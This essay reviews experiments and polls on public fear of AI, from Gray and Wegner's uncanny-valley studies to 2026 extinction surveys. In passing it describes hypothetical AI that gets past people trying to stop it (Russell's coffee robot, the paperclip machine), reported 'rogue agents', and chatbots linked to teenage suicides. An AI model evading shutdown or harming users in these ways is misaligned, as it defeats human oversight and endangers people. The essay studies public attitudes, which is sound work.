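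Researchers recruited 120 people in subway stations and university dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them a 12-second film of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, and others saw it from behind, where only wiring was visible. On a scale from 1 to 5 for feeling uneasy, unnerved and creeped out, people who saw the face averaged 1.77 and those who saw the wiring averaged 1.32. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar was more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning.

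The second experiment showed no face. Instead, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, another that it could plan ahead and act independently, and a third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The merely powerful computer scored 1.22 for creepiness, the planning one 1.36 and the feeling one 3.27. In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man. He scored 1.88 when described as normal, 1.98 when described as unable to make plans and 2.88 when described as unable to feel. Gray and Wegner concluded that people are "happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things", and that they expect other people to have feelings.

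The experiments were small, with about 15 people reading each description of the computer. The difference between reactions to the planning and feeling computers is also far larger than psychologists usually find, and some participants may have guessed what reaction the description was meant to get. Gray and Wegner warn that the uncanny valley has several causes. Monkeys show it too, so it can't always depend on beliefs about minds.

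The results suggest that a reader's reaction to the paperclip machine depends on whether they picture a computer or a person. A computer that plans and feels nothing resembles the second Delta-Cray, which bothered hardly anyone, while a person who plans and feels nothing resembles a psychopath. Omohundro chose the picture of a person when he compared his chess robot to a sociopath. Chatbots that talk like people may lead readers to picture a person too, though these experiments can't show whether they do.

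In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same recorded virtual-reality scene, which ZME Science describes as a short conversation in a plaza between a man and a woman, who complain about the heat and about a friend who is late. The researchers told some people that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and they also varied whether the characters were said to be following a script or acting for themselves. People who thought they were watching autonomous AIs sympathise with each other found the scene eeriest. They didn't find the characters any more or less human-looking than the other participants did, so the difference came from what they believed about the characters. But the eeriest characters seemed both to feel and to act independently, and the experiment couldn't show which of these mattered more.

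In four online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) described a new generation of robots to participants, who rated robots that could feel as eerier than robots that could plan, and robots that could plan as eerier than robots that were only tools. This confirms Gray and Wegner's main result but not their finding that the ability to plan doesn't make a machine eerie. Gray and Wegner may have missed a modest effect because their groups of 15 were too small. The differences shrank when the robots worked in nursing, which is mildly encouraging for Hinton, whose plan requires people to live with machines that care about them.

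### An assistant called Corion

Most imagined machines that feel also act for themselves, so people's reactions to the two traits are hard to separate. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in four experiments with 2,702 American adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself, which resembles agency, and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, which resembles experience.

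Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does sums and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room, and stopped doing sums to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed contented long afterwards. Other versions had both abilities or neither. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Finally, they judged whether AIs in general might harm people, such as future generations, and whether governments should ban certain advanced kinds.

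| Experiment | Participants | What the descriptions varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Higher with autonomy | No change |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Higher with sentience | Higher with sentience |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Higher with autonomy only | Lower with sentience |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | Higher with autonomy only | No change |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening than sentience does. In the first two experiments, each trait raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so this conclusion rests on the last two. The researchers suggest that sentience seemed threatening in the second experiment because readers took it as a sign of autonomy. Those who read about the sentient Corion rated its autonomy 37 points higher out of 100, though nobody had told them it could act for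 itself. In the later experiments, the descriptions stated whether the AI could act for itself, and sentience no longer made it seem more harmful. The third experiment also took place after the release of ChatGPT, which may have changed what people thought of a machine that seems to feel.

The effect of autonomy was consistent but very small. By a rough calculation from the fourth experiment, there is about a 53 per cent chance that a randomly chosen reader of a description of autonomous AI would see more harm in AI than a randomly chosen reader of a description of non-autonomous AI. If autonomy had no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

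The overtime story makes the experiments relevant to revenge, although the researchers included it for another purpose. A worker who can feel, and whose boss blames and overworks him, has a smaller version of Radius's grievance. If people feared revenge, they should have seen more danger when Corion could feel the injustice. In the two largest experiments they didn't, though they did become more willing to say that robots and AIs deserve respect. These results are only indirect evidence about revenge, because the researchers asked what harm AIs in general might do, not what Corion might do to its boss.

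### Creepy and dangerous

Gray and Wegner seem to have found that the ability to feel is what makes a machine frightening, while Pauketat and colleagues seem to have found that it is independence. Much of this conflict arises because the two teams measured different things. Gray and Wegner asked how creeped out people felt by one machine, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AIs were likely to do harm. Creepiness and danger don't always go together. A waxwork, for example, can be creepy without being dangerous. Similarly, a computer that feels hunger is strange, but nothing in its description suggests that it will act on that hunger.

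The teams also meant different things by independence. The Delta-Cray could carry out actions and plan ahead, much as a satnav or a chess program does. Corion could turn itself on and abandon the task people had given it. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* identifies the same confusion in robotics research, where "autonomy" sometimes means that the user has less control and sometimes that the robot has a sophisticated mind. People could easily accept a machine that plans and still dislike one that no longer does what they ask.

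The evidence suggests that feeling makes a machine seem eerie, and that independence makes it seem somewhat more dangerous. Novelists often use both. HAL would be dangerous even if it locked out the astronauts without a word, but people remember the scene where it says it is afraid.

### Being special

In the argument from gorillas and chickens, people stood to lose their safety or their rank. Psychologists make nearly the same distinction between realistic threats, to things like jobs and physical safety, and symbolic or identity threats, to people's sense of who they are.

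Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) studied the second kind in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*. They drew on research on human groups, whose members like to know what sets their group apart. In an earlier study, for example, gay participants thought that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred a boundary that mattered to them. Ferrari and colleagues expected a robot that could pass for human to blur the boundary between people and machines in a similar way.

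In two studies, people saw photographs of machines that looked nothing like humans, including a robot snake, walking robots with a human shape, and androids, one of them a copy of the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick. In the first study, with 182 participants, people thought the androids would do the most damage to humans and human identity, and the machines that looked nothing like humans the least. The robots' looks accounted for this, but how much mind people saw in them did not. In the second study, people also thought the androids did the most to undermine the difference between humans and machines, which explained why they expected more damage from the androids.

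The psychology paper *I, Robot* reports three studies that repeated the work with 55, 60 and 67 students from Radboud University in the Netherlands. It found the same pattern each time, including with a new set of photographs. Hardly any of the participants were men, and their average age was about 19. They also rated every robot's looks, its threat to human distinctiveness and the damage it might do in the same session, so an early answer could have influenced a later one. The damage was fairly mild compared with extinction. For example, one item was about whether the robot could harm relations between people.

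The last two studies also tested whether seeing a mind in a robot made it threatening in the same way as a human face did, and mostly it didn't. But in the second of these, people who saw more agency or feeling in the plainly mechanical robots expected more damage from them, while there was no clear link for androids. People may find a mind more worrying where they don't expect one. That would be relevant to a superintelligence in a data centre, which has no face, but the researchers found the pattern hard to interpret.

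Human distinctiveness also depends on what people can do. Ferrari and colleagues cite the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan's argument that people stopped thinking of chess as a typically human skill when computers learned to play it. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested a similar idea by having some people read about advances in AI. These people considered the qualities they thought machines lacked more essential to being human than people who had read about something else did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". It offers the consolation that Turing thought people would need, but only as long as people can find qualities that machines seem to lack. The experiment measured how people defined humanity, not whether they were afraid.

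An independent machine threatens more than people's pride. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) examined how people react to robots described as autonomous. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, such robots seemed more threatening to human safety and resources as well as to human identity and uniqueness, and people became more willing to halt robotics research. In the Corion experiments, autonomy had no effect on support for bans, perhaps because those bans concerned other things, such as AI-enhanced humans, which someone alarmed by a disobedient assistant might not care about.

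These results fit the fear that a machine will take people's place at the top. Stein and MacDorman (2024), in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, connect that fear with a belief, held in the Abrahamic religions for about three thousand years, that higher thought, emotion and creativity put humans at the "crown of creation". If they are right, the fear should be strongest where that belief is strong, which surveys could test. The experiments show that people can feel they have lost their place to a robot in a photograph, which has no wants, but they don't test whether a machine would want that place.

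### What people do with a machine they can't predict

Difficulty reading a machine's motives could frighten people directly, and it could also lead them to attribute motives to the machine. In a 2007 theory of anthropomorphism, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people see minds in things partly because they want to predict and control those things. Someone who doesn't know how a boat's engine works can still say that it hates cold mornings, and use that idea to predict when it will give trouble.

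In 2010, Waytz and colleagues found that people whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have its own beliefs and desires. People who tend to see minds everywhere might also remember more faults, but the researchers got similar results when they told some people that gadgets were predictable and others that they were unpredictable. So opacity may lead people to see a purpose in a machine that has only surprised them. Clark may have done the same when he called AI a "creature".

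Opacity also puts people off existing machines. De Freitas and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on why people resist AI tools and found five recurring complaints: the tools seem opaque, emotionless, rigid, too independent, and not human. The complaint about lack of emotion seems to conflict with Gray and Wegner's finding that people are unnerved by machines that seem to feel. The machine's job may explain the difference. A patient may want sympathy from whoever reads her scan but not from her printer, and people in experiments by Appel and colleagues found the robots less eerie in nursing.

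In experiments on diagnosing skin cancer, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people thought they understood a doctor's decision better than a computer's. They overestimated their understanding of both, but overestimated it more for the doctor. Some of the resistance to mysterious machines therefore comes from an exaggerated idea of how well we understand one another. The worry about a superintelligence's motives may still be justified, because people have long experience of living with doctors and none with a superintelligence.

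### Matter that thinks

In the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*, Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues that the fear has a single source. People are natural dualists, who feel that minds and physical objects are entirely different things, even if they know that thinking happens in the brain. We would be astonished if a ball began to roll by itself, but not if a man got up from the sofa and went to the fridge. A thinking machine belongs to both categories, because it is a physical object with a mind.

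Berent thinks this contradiction frightens people, and that they then mistake being frightened for being threatened. In her account, they project their fear onto the machine and see a faithful servant as a rebel. She finds the same process in the stories of the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and Frankenstein's creature. This would explain why such stories are much older than computers, and why the creation in them so often turns on its maker for no good reason. It would also mean that Ellison's readers were ready to accept the assumption he had to make, that machines loathe people.

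Berent cites good evidence that dualism is widespread, but none that it causes this fear. If dualism does cause it, people with stronger dualist intuitions should be more afraid of intelligent machines, and a computer that plans should disturb people because planning is thinking. But Gray and Wegner's planning computer disturbed almost nobody. Berent could answer that people are used to computers that plan but not to computers that feel. If so, familiarity matters a great deal, and the fear should fade as people get used to each new machine.

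Berent also thinks a takeover is nowhere close, partly because Siri listed McDonald's when asked for restaurants that weren't McDonald's. That example is now outdated, but her psychological argument doesn't depend on it, and she grants that the argument doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible.

### Why a robot in a story may be a poor guide

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) distinguishes seeing a threat from fearing it, which many studies conflate. Seeing a threat is a judgement, and fear is an emotion that may follow if the threat matters to someone and she sees no way of dealing with it. The paper borrows the example of a tiger, which frightens people much more in the jungle than in a zoo. Someone paid to read about Corion on a screen she can close is in a similar position to the zoo visitor.

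Their survey of 891 people in Germany supports the finding about autonomy in a more familiar setting. People weren't much bothered by a medical AI that recognised an illness or recommended a treatment, but they were more apprehensive about one that chose the treatment by itself. AI that screened applicants for jobs or loans also worried them more than AI in medicine, so the same ability can be more or less threatening depending on its use.

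If fear depends on having no way to cope, a superintelligence should be as frightening as anything could be, since it is supposed to defeat every countermeasure. But one theory that Kieslich and colleagues discuss predicts that people who see a grave threat and no remedy will avoid the subject or deny it. If so, people who give calm answers on a questionnaire may have thought about the danger and dismissed it, or they may be unable to bear thinking about it. Tests of the theory have had mixed results.

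The greatest difference between these experiments and Russell's argument is the machines. Kaspar moves about for 12 seconds, the Delta-Cray is described as hungry, and Corion reads about the wind. None of them could outdo people at anything important. Russell's argument about the coffee robot depends on a machine that can act on the world, plan ahead and get past the people who try to stop it. The autonomous Corion even gives up its goal when something more interesting comes along, whereas the paperclip machine is dangerous because it never would. Readers' reactions to Corion therefore don't show whether they accept or understand Russell's argument.

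A closer test would describe the same machine, far more capable than any person, to every participant and vary only its goal: revenge, power, making paperclips, helping people, or something nobody can find out. Researchers would have to ask participants separately whether the machine was creepy, whether it was dangerous, and what they would do about it, because the experiments so far give little reason to expect the three answers to match.

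## Who is afraid, and of what: surveys and countries

Pollsters can reach thousands of people, while psychologists reach dozens, and pollsters ask about the machines people already have in mind. Their surveys can show which fears are common, and whether the people who should be most afraid according to the theories about society actually are.

### Eight stories in Britain

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported how 1,078 British adults felt about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in books and films. Participants belonged to an online panel that a market research company ran for the BBC. They read one sentence about each hope and fear and rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. They also asked participants how likely each one was to come true.

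| Story | Gist of the sentence | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Machines replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Alienation | People come to prefer AI's company to one another's | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies become more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% |
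| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Immortality | AI medicine lets people live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Ease | Computers do more everyday tasks | 13% | 29% | 48% |

Nearly half were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people, but slightly more were concerned about obsolescence and alienation, two stories in which machines do only what people ask of them. Those two tied partly because the researchers meant obsolescence to be about work and alienation to be about company, but their sentence on obsolescence also mentioned relationships. The ranking has held up, though. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, and found that 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships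 and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs.

The sentence about an uprising leaves out what the computers would want. Respondents might mark it 1 because they expect Skynet, would hate to be second best, or think the computers will belong to their bank. We therefore can't divide the 45 per cent by what they think the computers would want.

Earlier in the survey, the researchers had asked people to describe AI as they would to a friend. A quarter of those who answered mentioned robots, and about 8 per cent expressed anxiety unprompted, some in a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". Far more people expressed concern after reading a worrying sentence.

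### The polls of autumn 2026

After the news about OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The survey began the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, so respondents may have been unusually anxious.

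Politico also published results for Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of adults in each country, and nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain.

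CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though most would rather slow development than stop it. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so by themselves.

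Respondents had to pick one fear even if they held both, so more than a third of Americans may fear autonomous machines. Still, even at the height of the publicity about rogue agents, more people chose humans as the greater worry.

The concern persisted into October, when the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

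### How the wording changes the answer

In these results, the share of Americans who fear extinction ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded.

| Date | Pollster | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
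| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Politico | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The two 2023 polls are the easiest to compare fairly because they were taken only a few weeks apart. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The Ipsos poll in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) was about a threat to civilization, which people could survive. The Ipsos wording, "could", is also easier to agree with than YouGov's "will".

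"Concerned" combines how bad something would be with how probable it is. A mother may be very concerned about meningitis and still think her son is unlikely to catch it. "Likely" removes most of that ambiguity, which is probably why The Argument, an online magazine, got the lowest figure, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters. "Moderate risk" is vaguer. One person might call a 1 per cent chance of extinction moderate, and another might call it enormous. Politico's scale also had a middle option that undecided people could easily choose. Some of the gap between The Argument's figure and Politico's 63 per cent must reflect the summer's events, but nobody can say how much.

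People also worry about extinction in general. In another YouGov survey, 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology", without any mention of AI, would end the human race. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and estimated that 4 per cent would choose AI and 42 per cent nuclear war. Most of those who told YouGov that year that they were concerned about AI evidently thought another cause was more likely.

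We can tell whether the fear is growing only by following the same question over time. Our World in Data points out that such data are rare, but YouGov repeated its 2023 question in November of that year. MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gave two more results.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
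| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points while AI systems became much more capable, then rose most of the way back, so the public's fear hasn't simply followed AI's capabilities. Concern may have fallen at first because people had used chatbots for two years and nothing terrible had happened to them. If so, fear fades with familiarity, as Berent's theory about matter that thinks seems to require.

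The later figures differ by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61 per cent and 44 per cent. President Trump had dismissed the warnings, and his opponents may have come to see AI as belonging to his rich allies. A change on only one side of politics is hard to explain as a judgement about what a superintelligence would want.

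### Believing in extinction and doing something about it

Of the voters polled by The Argument, 27 per cent thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put it among the two issues that mattered most to them. Jain (2026) calculates in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

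"Don't care" is a harsh explanation, because some voters may say "likely" without having thought about what it implies, and others may care but see nothing they can do. In the British survey of 2019, 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one of them wrote, "that shit's out of the bottle now". Kieslich and colleagues discussed a theory that people who see a grave threat and no remedy stop thinking about it, and these voters fit that theory.

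*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 American adults saw four messages at a time from a set of 18 and chose the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. This method makes participants choose, whereas on an ordinary questionnaire they can call everything important. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Even 18-to-24-year-olds, who found existential risk more compelling than most age groups did, ranked it fourth.

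Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble relating to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first fits their results badly. In their focus groups, people talking about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction. People don't seem to avoid the subject of death when they can picture it. The third explanation is better, since any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has any experience of a superintelligence.

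The experiment measured persuasion, and a message can frighten someone without persuading her to sign anything. It also took place before the events of 2026. Its results can help campaigners decide what to put on a leaflet, but they are weak evidence of how many people are afraid.

AI researchers also rarely name extinction as their main worry when they answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed replies from 4,260 people who had published papers on AI. When asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4 per cent named existential risk and 4.0 per cent named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent) and misuse (9.9 per cent). One person wrote that they weren't worried about a HAL or a Skynet but about how people would use much stupider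 machines.

A survey that asked researchers directly about extinction gave a very different impression. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them how likely it was. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher can hold that opinion and still answer "fake news" to O'Donovan's open-ended question, because fake news is already a problem. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It does show that most researchers were thinking of other concerns, but not that they consider extinction improbable.

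The paper is from March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024, and fewer than one in ten of those invited did so. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer, much smaller survey, in which the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether a self-improving system might be a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent found this very plausible and 33 per cent somewhat plausible, while most thought the greatest dangers came from how people would use AI. With so few participants, each of those percentages could easily be off by nine points.

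### Whether affluent white men are most afraid

In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about the harm AI might do, while men and better-off people were more optimistic. Cave's history of intelligence implied the reverse for sex and income: affluent white men should fear superintelligence most, because they have used their supposed intelligence to justify their position.

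This evidence is about AI's bad effects in general, which for a woman on a low wage may mean losing a call-centre job, whereas Cave's prediction is about a machine cleverer than everyone. *Scary Robots*, which Cave co-wrote, comes closer to that subject. Its survey found that 48 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women had heard the story that computers would become more powerful than people, as had 47 per cent of people in the higher social grades and 39 per cent in the lower ones. The class difference surprised Cave and colleagues, because the tabloids often illustrate news about AI with pictures of the Terminator. The researchers suggest that men know the story better because writers long aimed science fiction at teenage boys.

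People can know a story without fearing it. But the result would explain why so many people who write about superintelligence are well-off men, without assuming that they have more to lose.

AI researchers are a harder case for Cave's argument. Of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, 81 per cent were men and 71 per cent had doctorates, so few groups owe more of their standing to their intelligence. Yet only 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28 per cent of the British public in a separate survey. Cave could reply that these researchers are building the machine and expect to be on its side.

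Chiang's theory is that technologists see their own ruthless companies in the machine. The YouGov survey about "a technology" ending the human race doesn't support it either. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43 per cent were concerned, almost the same as the 41 per cent of all respondents. But the theory is about founders and executives, and a national poll includes hardly any of them.

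Race is the part of Cave's prediction with the least evidence. Politico's poll might have provided evidence on sex and class, but Blaze Media reported in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) that it had asked for details of who took part and received no answer by its deadline. Cheng and colleagues' study of the metaphors Americans use for AI found that women, older people and people of colour were more likely than others to describe AI as if it were human. People who see AI as humanlike might be more likely to imagine it having motives, good or bad, but the study didn't ask about superintelligence.

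People who claim to know a lot about AI seem to be more afraid of it than others are. In a YouGov survey from late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. They rated their own knowledge, and there can't have been many of them in a sample of 1,110, but the result is some evidence against the view that the fear comes mostly from ignorance.

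### Japan, China and everywhere else

Many writers say that East Asian traditions make superior machines less threatening. In Shinto, spirits can live in rocks, trees and tools, so the idea of a thinking object fits existing beliefs. Masahiro Mori, who described the uncanny valley, wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have the buddha-nature. Since 1952, Japanese children have grown up with Astro Boy, a robot who protects people. For China, the scholar Bing Song has argued that Confucian and Daoist thinkers never ranked human beings above everything else, and so have less to lose if something else takes that position. This complements Stein and MacDorman's suggestion that the fear comes from seeing humans as the crown of creation.

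The best comparison of fears is *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Mengchen Dong and colleagues (2024), who asked 500 people in each country how much they would fear an AI that worked as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Japan and China were among the least fearful countries, as the claim about traditions predicts. But Turkey was too, while India, Saudi Arabia and the United States were among the most fearful. Religion can't explain most of the differences between these countries, since Turkey and Saudi Arabia are both overwhelmingly Muslim, and most Indians follow Hinduism, which places gods in animals and rivers.

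Dong and colleagues had a different explanation, which they registered before collecting the data. People think a job needs certain qualities, such as fairness in a judge or warmth in a care worker, and they fear a machine in that job to the extent that they think it lacks them. Fear varies by country because people expect different things of judges and of machines. On this account, a Japanese patient could be calm about an AI doctor without having any view on whether robots have souls.

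Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* notes that Americans, Italians, Australians and Brazilians were the most concerned about AI's growing presence in daily life. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, the lowest share in the survey. South Korea was less worried than Japan, although more than a quarter of South Koreans are Christians and only about one in a hundred Japanese are. This counts against the idea that the Bible taught people to dread intelligent machines.

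Older research casts doubt on the idea that the Japanese are especially fond of robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people from seven countries, and the Japanese were quite concerned about how robots would affect society. East Asian stories about intelligent machines are also less friendly than their reputation. Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, also drew a volume of *Phoenix* in which the computers that govern the last human cities destroy them in a nuclear war. In the *Liezi*, an ancient Daoist book, an inventor shows a king an artificial man that sings and dances, then winks at the royal concubines. The furious king is ready to execute the inventor, who saves himself by taking the artificial man apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue.

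Opinions about AI also change faster than traditions do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos polls, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China. Language may matter as well. YouGov found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, although all nine countries have a Christian past. Perhaps people in the four English-speaking countries read one another's news. In Politico's poll, however, the French were roughly as worried about extinction as the British.

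A recent Russian poll asked about losing control of AI, a fear more closely related to superintelligence than concerns about AI in daily life. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of 1,800 adults questioned in early November thought it justified to fear that AI would escape human control, while 31 per cent thought such fears exaggerated. Among people over 60, 68 per cent thought the fear justified, against 49 per cent of those under 30. In the American poll of October, younger people were more worried, although that poll was about AI in general. Anyone who explains the fear by national tradition would have to explain why the age pattern differs between the two countries.

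All six countries in Politico's poll on extinction are Western and historically Christian. The surveys that cover Japan, China and India are mostly about AI at work or in daily life. Someone who is happy for a machine to read her X-ray may not want to be ruled by one, so the claim that Asian traditions make a *superior* machine less threatening has not been properly tested.

### The machine or its owners

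Many of the answers that pollsters count as fear of AI are about people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Gallup (2026), 27 per cent trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent the year before. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* describes Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which included AI for the first time in April 2026. About 52 per cent were afraid or very afraid that it would harm politics, and 50 per cent that it would harm the economy. More people, 61 per cent, were afraid of corrupt officials.

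Job loss is the most familiar worry, and it is growing. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. People could lose their jobs to AI even if it had no motives of its own, because employers may use it to save money.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October that he worried most about his job, and that he could imagine driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody". A pollster would count the first remark as a worry about employment and the second as a worry about extinction, but Theusch connected them because he could do nothing about either.

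Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose between harmful people and autonomous agents, and a third chose the agents. No other question in these polls comes as close to addressing the machine's own motives. But the two options overlap, because if a company built a superintelligence for profit without knowing how to control it, and the superintelligence killed everyone, people would have done harm with AI and an agent would have acted alone. Yudkowsky and Soares might find it hard to choose between the options.
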